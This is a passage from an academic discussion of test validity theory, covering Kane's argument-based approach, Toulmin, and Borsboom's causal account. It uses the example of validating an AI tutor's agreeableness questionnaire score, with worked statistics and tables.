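Shepard's remedy, which draws on Kane's method of ordering evidence into inferences, was to identify what a testing practice claims to do and collect evidence for that claim first. If a developer claims that choosing tutors by agreeableness score gives pupils better tutors, the first study should compare lessons from high-scoring and low-scoring assistants, and factor analysis of the questionnaire could come later. Messick saw the advantage of setting priorities this way, but he warned that an argument may be incomplete or irrelevant, and he kept his six aspects as a check for omissions.

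## Kane's interpretation/use argument

The tutor's developer can use Messick's six aspects to identify kinds of evidence, but not to decide which to collect first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, described a similar problem: testers had precise instructions for each kind of validity study but little guidance on which to carry out. He compared them to the passengers in an old joke whose pilot tells them that the plane is lost because a storm has knocked out the radio and compass, but that a tail wind is making it very fast. Of the 25 standards on validity in the 1985 edition of the *Standards*, 16 dealt with criterion studies.

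Kane expected testers to choose whatever evidence was easiest to collect. Because almost any study could be relevant, nobody could tell how far a validation had progressed. Cronbach and Messick advised testers to examine the most serious rival explanations of their scores. Kane accepted this advice, but pointed out that possible rivals are endless, so a tester with no other guide ends up answering the loudest critics. He wanted testers to make a positive case first and use it to decide which evidence they needed.

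### Stating the claims, then evaluating them

Kane divides validation into two steps. The tester first writes down every inference and assumption that leads from the test answers to the conclusions and decisions. Kane called this the interpretive argument in 1990 and later the interpretation/use argument. The tester then evaluates whether this argument is coherent and complete and whether its inferences and assumptions are plausible. The evidence and reasoning in the second step form a separate validity argument. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on “Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores”*, reduces Kane's approach to the same two steps and praises his account as the clearest available.

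Brennan was commenting on Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), in which Kane argues that testers validate interpretations and uses, not the test itself. More ambitious claims need more support, but testers make them because they are usually more useful. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, gives the example of 20 items on statistical hypothesis testing. A teacher who takes the scores as a sign of achievement in one course may only need to check the items against the course objectives and estimate how well the scores generalize to similar items. A broader interpretation of the same scores would require much stronger evidence.

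Writing the argument down also gives the tester an order of work, since Kane recommends starting with the assumptions that look most doubtful beforehand.

### Toulmin's parts of an argument

Kane takes his model of an argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed practical reasoning in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). An argument moves from data to a claim. A warrant is the general rule that permits the move, and backing is the evidence for the warrant. A rebuttal states the conditions under which the warrant does not apply. The table shows these parts in one step that the tutor's developer might make.

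| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | The assistant scored 4.4 on the agreeableness questionnaire. |
| Claim | Pupils will rate the assistant as courteous. |
| Warrant | Assistants that score above 4 receive high courtesy ratings from pupils. |
| Backing | Pupils rated many assistants, and the high scorers received the better ratings. |
| Rebuttal | The tutoring prompt brings out a brusque persona, or the assistant has only learned how considerate people fill in questionnaires. |

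In conversation, people usually give the data and the claim but leave out the warrant. "It scored 4.4, so pupils will like its manners" sounds reasonable until someone writes down the warrant, a general rule about assistants that could easily be false. The developer has no backing for it yet.

### From answers to a decision

Arguments about test scores tend to use the same few inferences, each with its own warrant.

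Scoring is the step from the answers to a score. In the tutor example, it turns 300 ratings into a score of 4.4. This step assumes that the scoring rule is appropriate and that the ratings depend on the content of the items.

Generalization takes the tester from this score to the average the respondent would obtain over all the items, wordings and occasions that the tester would accept as equivalent. Kane points to generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that estimates how much error each of these sources adds. For the tutor, the ten scored values have a standard deviation of 0.53. If the developer treats the items as a random sample of possible agreeableness items, the standard error of the score is

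$$\frac{0.53}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.17,$$

and the 95 percent interval, which is wide because there are only ten items, runs from about 4.0 to 4.8. Asking each item 3,000 times instead of 30 would hardly narrow it, because repetition removes only the noise within items. The developer needs more items, and would need other wordings of the instruction to learn how much those matter.

In extrapolation, the tester draws conclusions about the target domain, which extends beyond tasks that resemble the test. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, an article about validating international examinations, defines this domain to include other tasks that fit the syllabus and relevant tasks in later study or employment. The tutor's target domain is lessons with real pupils, where nobody asks the assistant to rate itself.

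A decision inference leads from the expected performance to an action. It depends on a rule, such as a minimum score, and on a judgment of how good or bad the possible outcomes are. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework for educators, treats a defensible decision about the person tested as the ultimate purpose of every assessment.

Some testers want to infer a theoretical construct that explains performance. Kane treats this as a further inference whose warrant can only come from a theory. A tester can describe how a respondent behaves across a domain without saying why. To attribute the behaviour to the respondent's agreeableness, the tester needs a theory that connects the two and evidence that the theory is right.

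The inferences form a chain, so strong evidence for one does not make up for missing evidence for another. A developer could sample items and wordings so thoroughly that the score hardly varied and still have no evidence about lessons.

### A modest claim about courtesy

Suppose the developer claims only that pupils who use this model version under this system prompt will give it an average courtesy rating of at least 4 out of 5. This claim does not mention a trait. The table sets out the argument if the developer starts from the questionnaire, with a final step for choosing the assistant.

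| Inference | Assumption | Supporting evidence | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The ratings respond to what the items say. | Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items give similar averages after scoring. | The assistant gives high numbers to opposite statements. |
| Generalization | Equivalent items and instructions would give about the same score. | Scores vary little over new items and reworded instructions. | The score falls to 3.5 when the developer rephrases the instruction. |
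| Extrapolation | Assistants with higher scores receive higher courtesy ratings from pupils. | Scores and pupils' ratings correlate clearly across the thirty candidates. | The correlation is near zero. |
| Decision | Courtesy makes a tutor better, and an average of 4 is enough. | Pupils of courteous tutors learn more or persist longer. | Courteous tutors leave more mistakes uncorrected. |

The scoring inference looks sound, since the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items agree closely. Generalization is uncertain but easy to test. Extrapolation is the weakest inference, because Contreras found almost no relation between models' self-ratings and people's ratings of their replies, and nobody has shown that the same is not true of lessons.

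The developer can avoid most of this weakness by having pupils take trial lessons with the assistant under the real system prompt and rate its courtesy afterwards. Scoring then depends on pupils using the rating scale as intended, and extrapolation covers only the difference between trial lessons and paid ones. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in generalization, because the pupils and lessons in the trial may not represent future ones.

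Say 200 lessons receive an average rating of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8. If 200 different pupils each took one lesson, the 95 percent interval is 4.39 to 4.61. If 20 pupils took ten lessons each, and half of the variance in ratings comes from differences between pupils, the lessons are worth far fewer independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{200}{1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 36.$$

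The interval widens to between about 4.24 and 4.76, which is still above 4, so the modest claim still holds. But a rival candidate that averaged 4.4 in a similar trial would be indistinguishable from this one, so the developer could not justify choosing between them on courtesy.

The trial supports a prediction of ratings for this version, this prompt and pupils like those in the trial. The developer can add other observable outcomes, such as how often the assistant corrects a repeated mistake, and collect evidence for each. Combined with evidence that these outcomes matter to pupils, this is enough to choose a tutor without naming a trait.

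The modest claim does not extend to conditions that the trial left out, such as teenagers if only younger children took part, or a subject the assistant did not teach. It also does not explain the ratings. Pupils may have found the assistant courteous because it praised everything they wrote, in which case an instruction to be strict about errors could lower its ratings. An established trait would be valuable because it would predict conduct in many untested situations. Kane likewise describes construct interpretations as more useful but harder to validate.

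### The claim that the model is agreeable

The ambitious claim is about the trained model, as something that remains the same whoever uses it.

| Inference | Assumption | Supporting evidence | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The ratings respond to what the items say. | The same as for the modest claim. | The same as for the modest claim. |
| Generalization | The score belongs to the model, so it holds under any ordinary prompt. | Scores stay similar under many system prompts and without one. | One sentence of role-playing instructions moves the score by a whole point. |
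| Extrapolation | The model treats people considerately wherever it meets them. | Independent raters find it considerate with pupils, customers and rude users. | Its self-ratings are unrelated to its conduct. |
| Theoretical construct | One attribute, agreeableness, explains both the self-ratings and the conduct. | A theory predicts new results in advance and explains them better than its rivals do. | A learned self-description and separately trained politeness explain the results equally well. |
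| Decision | Agreeable tutors teach better than others. | Pupils learn more from agreeable assistants. | Agreeable assistants let mistakes stand. |

Generalization already looks doubtful for some models, since a role-playing prompt moved GPT-4's openness score by more than a point in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics*. The developer could narrow the claim to the assistant's default persona. Extrapolation is as weak as it was for the modest claim and now has to cover a much larger target domain, though a better questionnaire might strengthen it.

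The inference to a construct is the weakest because more data alone will not repair it. There is no agreed theory of what agreeableness is in a language model, or of how it would produce both a questionnaire score and patience with a pupil. Without one, the developer has no warrant to connect the data with the claim, and cannot tell which results would count against it. Lederman (2018), in *Writing Assessment Validity*, examined a related difficulty in college writing courses, where Kane's approach is applied to a subject that scholars theorize in "elusive ways".

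The developer could make a claim of intermediate strength without relying on the theory. It could define agreeable conduct as a list of behaviours, such as acknowledging a pupil's frustration or disagreeing without contempt. It could then sample situations in which each behaviour could occur and have raters judge what the assistant does. "Agreeable" would name an average over that domain of behaviour and would not explain anything. The developer would have to publish the list so that readers knew what the word covered.

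A developer may also try to assemble the ambitious argument from other researchers' results. One study might show that questionnaire scores are related to agreeableness, and another that agreeable assistants make better tutors. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) deals with this kind of reasoning, asking what entitles anyone to join two claims that each have their own support. Correlations show why the join is risky. If $X$ is the questionnaire score, $Y$ agreeableness and $Z$ the quality of lessons, then $r_{XZ}$ can lie anywhere in the range

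$$r_{XY}\,r_{YZ} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{XY}^2)(1 - r_{YZ}^2)}.$$

If both known correlations are 0.5, the correlation between scores and lesson quality could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.0, so high scorers could be worse tutors. Multiplying the two correlations gives 0.25, but this estimate holds only if agreeableness is the sole connection between scores and lessons. Both calculations assume that the two correlations describe the same respondents. If one comes from prompted personas and the other from separate models, the developer has no basis for combining them.

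### New versions and new prompts

The modest claim applies to a specific model version and system prompt. When either changes, the evidence is about a system that the service no longer runs. A developer may replace the model behind a chat assistant without changing the assistant's name.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) classifies generalization to other AI system versions as external validity, alongside generalization to other populations, tasks and organizations. It also warns that evidence for a construct in one condition does not guarantee equivalent measurement in another. A questionnaire that measured agreeableness well under a neutral prompt would still need checking under the tutoring prompt. Kane similarly argues that when new needs and new understandings change an interpretation, the evidence required to validate it changes too.

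The change determines how much of the argument the developer has to recheck. Adding a line to the system prompt that tells the tutor to be strict about errors does not affect the scoring rule, but it casts doubt on the generalization from earlier trials and on the decision. A new model version affects every inference. For example, it may give high ratings to opposite statements when the old version did not. The developer can save work by repeating the study for the weakest inference first, which for the modest claim means running another trial with pupils.

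It is also possible to treat versions as one more source of error. Suppose six successive versions received courtesy ratings averaging 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between versions. If the next version comes from the same process, the 95 percent prediction interval for its rating is

$$4.5 \pm 2.57 \times 0.15 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{6}},$$

or about 4.1 to 4.9. The developer could then claim that the next version will probably also average above 4. But the calculation treats updates as random draws, and they are not. A company that decides to train its assistant to flatter users less has changed the process, and the six earlier versions may say little about the result.

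### Claims first in AI evaluation

Researchers who evaluate AI systems have developed similar methods. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a measurement, such as the share of questions a system answers correctly, from an evaluation, which interprets the measurement in context, and from a claim made on that basis. It also distinguishes claims about a criterion, which people can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they cannot. The further a claim is from the measurement, the more evidence it needs.

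Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim that a system can answer questions of this kind depends mainly on whether GPQA covers the subjects and whether the result holds in other settings. If the claim is that the system can answer scientific questions in general, GPQA accuracy also has to predict success on other measures, such as graduate examinations, and they find no evidence that it predicts later performance. A claim about general reasoning needs all of this and evidence that GPQA measures reasoning. GPQA might reward memorized knowledge, and its creators have not compared it with other tests of reasoning.

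The table applies the same distinctions to the tutor.

| Claim | Relation to the questionnaire | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant will again rate itself about 4.4. | The developer has measured this directly. | Suitable items, and the same result in other settings |
| Pupils will rate it as courteous. | This is a different observable quantity. | A correlation between scores and pupils' ratings |
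| It is agreeable, so pupils will rate it as courteous. | A construct connects the two. | Evidence for the construct and for its link to courtesy |
| It is agreeable. | The claim is about the construct itself. | Internal structure, convergent and discriminant evidence |

Salaudeen and colleagues compare their framework to that of Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who objected to Messick's practice of putting all evidence under construct validity. Salaudeen's group divides the evidence into content, criterion, construct, external and consequential validity, then decides which kinds a particular claim needs most. Kane begins instead with the steps of the reasoning, which makes an omitted step easier to see. In practice, the developer would run almost the same study to test extrapolation from a questionnaire to lessons as to test criterion validity for pupils' ratings.

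Rather than discard a flawed measurement, someone can also use *Measurement to Meaning* in reverse, to find a narrower claim that the measurement does support. This suits a field in which one group publishes a questionnaire study and another uses the results. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that those involved agree beforehand on how much risk to accept, demand more evidence where errors would do more harm, and record the reasons for their decision. The same evidence could therefore be enough to justify using a courteous assistant in a quiz game but not as a tutor that children use alone. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers based on the same work, starts with the question of what exactly is being claimed.

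For constructs, however, Salaudeen and colleagues return to Cronbach and Meehl. They consider a nomological network essential to a claim about a construct, and say that explicit networks for AI constructs are missing. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* instead starts with the concept, using a four-level framework in which researchers define it before building an instrument.

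Most research on models' trait scores is organised by type of evidence. Neither Serapio-García and colleagues nor Vasiliuk and colleagues lay out a chain of inferences from a model's answers to a decision about how to use it. Lin comes closer by matching each kind of claim with the evidence it needs.

### Objections

Under Kane's standard, an interpretation is valid if it is clearly stated and supported by appropriate evidence. A developer could therefore meet the standard by claiming very little. For example, the interpretation "The score summarizes how the assistant rated itself on ten items in March" is clear, and 300 recorded answers fully support it, so the developer could truthfully call it valid.

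Kane's separation of interpretation from use limits what this achieves, since he holds that validating an interpretation does not validate a use that depends on it. Once the developer chooses the tutor because of its score, the argument must also include the assumption that scores are related to good tutoring, and the March summary contains no evidence for that. Rejecting a use also need not invalidate the interpretation behind it.

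One difficulty remains because developers write their own arguments. A company could publish the trivial interpretation while privately relying on the ambitious one, or it could leave out the relevant assumption. Kane expects the written argument to help critics find hidden assumptions, but it can do so only if they can also see how the company uses the scores.

Parents who see the word "agreeable" on the service's website will probably think that the tutor is kind and has their child's interests at heart, even if the developer defines the word as an average over listed behaviours. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* observes that discussions of validity have concentrated on the interpretations test developers intend, although score users often struggle to interpret scores as intended. Messick had already asked testers to examine the value implications of their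 labels.

Kane can answer part of this objection, because he requires testers to evaluate the consequences of a proposed use, and negative consequences can make the use unacceptable. Advertising is a use, so the developer would need to know what the label leads parents to expect. The developer could show the label to a hundred parents and ask how they think the tutor would treat a child who keeps making the same mistake. If most expect patient correction, the developer should either add that claim to the argument and test it, or choose a label that is much harder to misunderstand, such as "Pupils in our trial rated it as courteous."

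But the objection remains strong, because Kane's approach evaluates the interpretation that the tester proposes, and parents never see the interpretation/use argument. A definition in a technical document does little to control how people understand an ordinary word. The risk of misunderstanding is greater for a chat assistant than for a school examination, because the assistant's fluent conversation already encourages people to attribute a character to it.

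The last objection is that an argument can be sound without showing what the test measures. Freiesleben thinks Cronbach and Meehl's network fills this gap, because the network gives the construct its meaning, while Kane's account concentrates on what people may infer from scores. Hathcoat contrasts Kane's approach with the causal account, in which the attribute has to exist.

Kane would reply that a tester who claims to measure an attribute must add that inference to the argument and support it with a theory, while a tester who only predicts ratings does not need one. This is reasonable for the modest claim about ratings, because a tester can find out whether pupils will give a language model a 4 for courtesy without settling what courtesy is in a language model. For the ambitious claim about an attribute, the reply covers where a theory belongs in the argument, but not what the theory must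 show for the claim to be true.

*Argumentation Surrounding Argument-Based Validation* (2020), a review of 83 papers, found broad agreement among scholars about what the argument-based approach is and why it matters, but disagreement about how structured a validation should be. Two careful evaluators could divide the same case into different inferences and disagree about which is weakest. For the claim that a model is agreeable, one might stop at extrapolation because the model's self-ratings do not predict its conduct, and never ask for a theory. The other might ask for the theory first, because without it nobody can say which conduct the self-ratings should predict.

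## Validity as an attribute that exists and causes the responses

Kane asks for a theory from anyone who claims to measure an attribute, but a theory can be well argued and still be wrong. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, state what has to be the case for the claim to be true. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if

1. the attribute exists, and
2. variations in the attribute cause variations in the results of the measurement.

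A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and higher temperatures make the mercury expand. The tutor's questionnaire meets them if agreeableness is a real property of chat assistants and differences in it produce differences in the ratings. The developer may also care about accurate predictions, a supporting network of laws and benefits to pupils, but on this account none of them is part of validity.

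### Validity and validation

Borsboom had already worked out most of the argument in his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. He begins by distinguishing validation, the activity in which testers collect correlations, compare groups and look for rival explanations, from validity, the property they hope the test has. Physicists may spend decades testing a theory, but its truth does not depend on their progress. Borsboom thinks most writers on validity have written about validation instead. Messick, for instance, defined validity as a judgment, whereas Borsboom considers it the property that testers judge.

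Messick and Kane apply the word "valid" to interpretations of scores, not to tests. Borsboom replies with an invented "number test", whose only item asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the results as measuring no psychological attribute, and reports that they do not correlate with height, IQ or extraversion. This interpretation is well supported, so it should count as valid under Messick and Kane's definition, although the test measures nothing. One could object that nobody meant the definition to cover interpretations like this. Borsboom answers that the interpretations people care about all have the form "test X measures attribute Y", and that calling one of them valid adds nothing to calling it true.

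In the earlier paper *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh call a test valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure the attribute. They then had to say what "measure" means, and found that three theories of measurement give different answers about whether IQ tests are valid.

| Theory | What it takes to measure something | Do IQ scores measure intelligence? |
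|---|---|---|
| Fundamental measurement theory | The numbers preserve relations that one can observe between people. | No, because people with different patterns of answers can receive the same score. |
| Classical test theory | The expected score rises with the attribute. | Yes, but the scores also measure everything else that rises with them. |
| Latent variable theory | The expected score rises with one unobserved variable and, once that is fixed, with nothing else. | Yes, if intelligence is that variable. |

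Neither logic nor data forced a choice between the theories. Borsboom and his two coauthors concluded, "much to our surprise", that validity involves norms and values, as Messick had said. Borsboom withdrew that conclusion in the preface to his dissertation. He now held that measurement runs from the world to the instrument, and that the natural way to understand this direction is as cause and effect.

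### Meaning and reference

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws. Borsboom objects that a term can have a meaning without referring to anything. He distinguishes meaning from reference with an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, in which "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning but both refer to Venus. Testers who say that a test measures people's attitude to nuclear energy are referring to something, so they would contradict themselves if they added that attitudes do not exist. On Borsboom's reading, Cronbach and Meehl's criterion allows this contradiction because it requires only that the test's correlations match the relations in the theory.

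A match between the expected and observed correlations also doesn't show what the test measures. Borsboom imagines a network in which intelligence correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour, and an IQ test that correlates 0.5 with a knowledge test and −0.4 with months spent in prison. These data fit the network, but they would fit equally well if the test measured diligence or length of schooling. The tutor's questionnaire has the same problem, since a habit of choosing socially approved answers could also produce the expected correlations.

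Borsboom keeps the network, but only as evidence. A mismatch is a sign that something is wrong, and a match supports the hypothesis that an attribute produces the scores. He points out that Cronbach, Meehl and Messick all tell testers to rule out rival hypotheses, which requires a main hypothesis for them to rival. The obvious candidate is that the attribute exists and affects the results. His version also lets psychologists conjecture that a test measures something before they have any laws about it. He expects research to produce those laws, so requiring them at the start makes little sense.

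### Correlation and measurement

Borsboom thinks that many psychologists who have given up validating tests against a criterion still think of validity as a correlation, now between test scores and the construct. He rejects this view for three reasons.

Almost everything in the social sciences correlates with almost everything else. If a correlation made a test valid, every test would be valid to some degree for nearly every attribute. A scale does not measure height, even though height and weight correlate at about 0.80.

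Even a perfect correlation between test scores and an attribute does not make the test valid, because the attribute must cause the responses. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance from the observer, so the two may correlate perfectly. But a device that records loudness does not measure light, because the light does not cause the sound. Training could similarly link an assistant's self-ratings to its politeness. If a company rewards its assistant for describing itself as kind and, separately, for greeting users politely, the two will increase together across the company's models, although neither causes the other.

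A valid measurement can also have no correlation with the attribute. A metre stick measures length perfectly well, but in a collection of rods of equal length there are no differences for its readings to follow. A less extreme version is easy to calculate. If a score is the sum of the attribute, with standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$, and unrelated noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_\varepsilon$, the correlation between score and attribute is

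$$r = \frac{\sigma_\theta}{\sqrt{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}}.$$

Suppose the noise in an agreeableness score has a standard deviation of 0.2. Among assistants whose agreeableness has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between score and agreeableness is 0.93. Among thirty candidates with such similar training that their standard deviation is only 0.05, the correlation is 0.24. The questionnaire works the same way in both groups, so the low correlation does not show that the questionnaire is invalid, though it is a poor way to choose among the thirty.

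Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden therefore argue that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes. This is a problem for language models, because most of the available studies report relations between scores.

### Phlogiston

Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning bodies gave off. A chemist could weigh charcoal before and after burning it and record the loss as phlogiston, although no such substance exists. The theory accounted for many observations, and capable chemists accepted it until Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as combination with oxygen.

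*The end of construct validity* (Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues, 2009) uses phlogiston to argue against the view that validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation. On that view, phlogiston measurements were valid while the theory was accepted and became invalid when it was rejected, although the chemists' instruments had not changed. On the causal account, they were never valid, because phlogiston never existed. The readings still had a real cause, since burning charcoal gets lighter as its carbon leaves as a gas.

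Kane had written that the validity of a proposed interpretation or use depends on how well the evidence supports it. Borsboom and Markus (2013) object in *Truth and evidence in validity theory* that an interpretation could then be highly valid but false. They consider this a gap in Kane's theory, though they suggest several ways he could address it.

A good defence of Kane's definition is that testers, like the chemists, can approach the truth only through evidence. Telling them that a test is valid only if the attribute exists gives them nothing extra to check. Borsboom accepts that nobody can verify an interpretation conclusively, any more than physicists can verify quantum theory, but he denies that the definition should therefore mention evidence. In criminal law, juries convict on evidence, but people call a conviction wrongful when the defendant did not commit the crime, however strong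 the evidence was. Someone who finds that a respected test never measured anything needs a similar way to describe the mistake.

The disagreement hardly affects what a careful tester does next, but it affects how people read published conclusions about validity. *Whose consensus is it anyway?* (2012), a comment on this debate, attributes many of the problems in validity theory to the two meanings of "validity". Serapio-García and colleagues concluded that some models yield valid scores under specific prompts. This fairly describes their correlations if "valid" is a summary of evidence, but in Borsboom's sense it would mean that agreeableness exists in those models and affects their answers, which correlations across prompts cannot establish.

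In *Frankenstein's validity monster*, Borsboom and Wijsen (2016) add the justification of test use as a separate question and match each question to a branch of philosophy.

| Question | Branch of philosophy | The tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test measure the attribute? | Ontology, the study of what there is | Do differences in agreeableness produce differences in the ratings? |
| Is there enough evidence to think so? | Epistemology, the study of knowledge | Have studies ruled out other causes of the ratings? |
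| Is it right to use the test in this way? | Ethics | Should children get a tutor that the developer chose by this score? |

They argue that success on one question cannot make up for failure on another, since IQ tests do not become better measures if society benefits from their use. This agrees with Cizek's separation of meaning from use, although he would centre the first question on evidence, whereas they centre it on truth. They concede that their definition is awkward for educational testing, where most tests draw on a mixture of knowledge and it is hard to name one entity behind the scores, but they think the testing industry should not respond by loosening the definition.

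Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, finds it odd to equate validity with measurement, because the word "validity" is then redundant. He is right, but the developer loses nothing. The developer can drop the word "valid" and ask whether the questionnaire measures agreeableness, meaning whether agreeableness exists in the model and causes its responses.

### Which property exists, and in what

Deciding whether agreeableness exists in a chat assistant requires knowing what property the word stands for and which respondent is supposed to have it. The possible properties differ for the three kinds of respondent.

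| Respondent | What agreeableness could be | Does it exist? | Could it cause the ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | A lasting disposition, which training produced, to treat people considerately under most prompts | Unknown | Yes, if the disposition also affects how the model rates itself |
| A persona | The internal state into which a prompt puts the model for one conversation | Plausible, since prompts reliably change answers | Yes, during that conversation |
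| A set of outputs | The average considerateness of those outputs | Yes, by definition | No, because an average cannot cause the answers that make it up |

For the trained model, the developer has to define the disposition independently of the questionnaire. If agreeableness were only a tendency to give high ratings to agreeable items, it would exist, but it would explain the ratings no better than a "power to cause sleep" explains why a sleeping pill works. Treating people considerately is a better definition, because the model could be considerate and rate itself low, or be inconsiderate and rate itself high. Role-playing prompts change the scores a lot, but the model could still have a stable disposition when nobody asks it to play a part, just as a kind actor can play a villain. The effect of these prompts does show that a score from one prompt may reveal little about that disposition.

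When a language model answers a questionnaire as a persona, the respondent is the model, not the character. A nurse whom a researcher invents in a fifty-word description does not exist, so she has no agreeableness to cause the responses. If anything real corresponds to her agreeableness, it is a state of the model while it processes the description.

Defining an attribute as a set of outputs removes the doubt about whether it exists, but the attribute then cannot explain those outputs. Borsboom discusses a similar case, socio-economic status, which researchers construct from income, education and neighbourhood rather than treat as a hidden cause of them. He calls this indexing, as distinct from measurement, and regards the choice of ingredients as a matter of convention and usefulness. A model's trait score is an index in this sense if a construct is a pattern of responses, as Ye and colleagues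 define it. The same is true if the developer uses "agreeable" to mean an average over a published list of behaviours. The developer may then report that the assistant is agreeable, but not that it comforted a pupil because it is agreeable.

This account does not require an assistant to have feelings, because a state of the program that makes its replies more considerate would be a real property even if the assistant experienced nothing. Whether that state should have the same name as the human trait is a separate question. *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) relates Borsboom's and Messick's concepts of validity to scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe things that exist even where nobody can observe them. Philosophers still dispute whether measurement requires realism. A sceptic about mental traits will first reject the condition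 that the attribute exists.

Stone argues in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* that part of the confusion about construct validity comes from failing to separate the validity of a measure, which is relative to a construct, from the legitimacy of the construct itself. The distinction is useful to the developer because the two faults need different repairs. If agreeableness is a sensible attribute for assistants but the ten items fail to measure it, better items will help. They will not help if there is no separate attribute to measure, as the merging of four traits across the 244 models of Zierahn and colleagues may indicate. Borsboom's two conditions make a similar distinction, since one concerns the attribute and the other the test. But he would call the questionnaire invalid in both cases, and the developer could not tell from that verdict alone which fault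 to repair.

Stone also defines construct validity in terms of belief. A measure has it if and only if people are sufficiently justified in believing that it tracks the construct. Larroulet Philippi, a philosopher who has examined causal definitions of validity, classes this as an account of validation and objects that Stone does not explain what tracking means. A causal condition is one way to explain tracking.

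Feest (2020), in *Construct validity in psychological tests*, denies that validity is all or nothing. Her example is the Implicit Association Test, a test of implicit bias that infers attitudes people do not report from how quickly they sort words into paired categories. Some psychologists say that people cannot detect their own implicit attitudes, and others say that people can detect them but that they come to mind automatically. Feest argues that a test can be valid for a "lumpy" construct, which covers two or more distinct phenomena, without being valid for a finer one. A test can also measure some components of a construct and miss the rest. She describes research as a cycle in which an everyday concept suggests a test and the results help refine the concept, so low validity is not in itself a reason to give up the construct.

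Agreeableness in chat assistants seems to lump several traits together. It covers politeness, concern for others and a willingness to give way, and a tutor needs more of some of these than others. Borsboom rejects degrees of validity because he thinks the idea comes from confusing validity with correlation. He could redescribe Feest's cases without degrees, by saying that the questionnaire is valid for politeness and invalid for giving way. That description is more precise, but researchers can offer it only after they have separated the components. Feest's description applies before then, which is the current stage of research on language models.

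### Differences between models and changes within one

The second condition is about variation. An assistant's agreeableness can in principle be varied in two ways, by switching to another assistant or by changing something about the same one. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) shows why this difference matters for people, using the claim that Einstein would not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence. That claim is about a cause of what one man did, but the usual statistical models of traits come from testing many people once and explain only why people differ from one another.

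Suppose that 70 percent of people at John's level of intelligence solve a certain problem. Each of them might have a 70 percent chance on any attempt, or seven in ten might always solve it while the rest never do. One round of testing cannot distinguish these possibilities. To infer that John himself has a 70 percent chance, psychologists have to assume that the model describes each person as it describes the population, an assumption they call local homogeneity. Testing it would require giving John the same problem repeatedly and erasing his memory after each attempt, so Borsboom and his co-authors conclude that it is untestable.

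Researchers can perform this experiment on a chat assistant. Each new conversation starts from the same parameters and, if the service stores nothing between conversations, with no memory of the last one. Contreras asked each item 30 times in this way. Researchers can therefore compare the variation in one assistant's answers with the differences between assistants, instead of assuming that the two match. Sühr and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, so the models behaved more like people who always or never solve the problem.

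Even with this advantage, evidence about one kind of variation is not evidence about the other. The table gives invented figures for three assistants, each given a plain prompt and the same prompt with a line telling it to be kind. Raters judged how gently each assistant treated pupils.

| Assistant | Score, plain prompt | Gentleness, plain prompt | Score, kind prompt | Gentleness, kind prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
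| A | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| C | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

The added line raises both the score and the gentleness of every assistant, but under either prompt, the assistants with higher scores are less gentle. A developer could therefore use the questionnaire to check whether a prompt edit has taken effect, but choosing an assistant by its score would mean picking A, the least gentle of the three.

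The results of Serapio-García and colleagues are relevant to the first of these uses. The comparisons between models by Contreras and by Meyer and colleagues are relevant to the second, which is the one the tutoring service has in mind. Borsboom claims only that differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores, which he considers a much weaker claim than that John's intelligence causes John's IQ score. The parallel claim for assistants is that some candidates score higher than others because they are more agreeable. A comparison of candidates cannot support the stronger claim that a particular assistant scored 4.4 because it is agreeable.

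### A real cause with the wrong name

Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the variation between models to a tendency to choose high numbers regardless of the item's content. This tendency exists, and differences in it cause differences in answers. A questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items would therefore meet both of Borsboom's conditions for a valid test of this tendency, even if it were titled "Agreeableness".

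The wording of the items determines how much of the tendency reaches the score. Suppose it accounts for 85 percent of the combined variance of tendency and trait, within the range that Meyer and colleagues found. Ignoring noise, the trait supplies 15 percent of the variance in scores on ten forward-keyed items. On the tutor's scale, with six forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items, only a fifth of the tendency stays in the score, so its variance shrinks to a twenty-fifth and the trait's share becomes

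$$\frac{0.15}{0.15 + 0.85/25} \approx 0.82.$$

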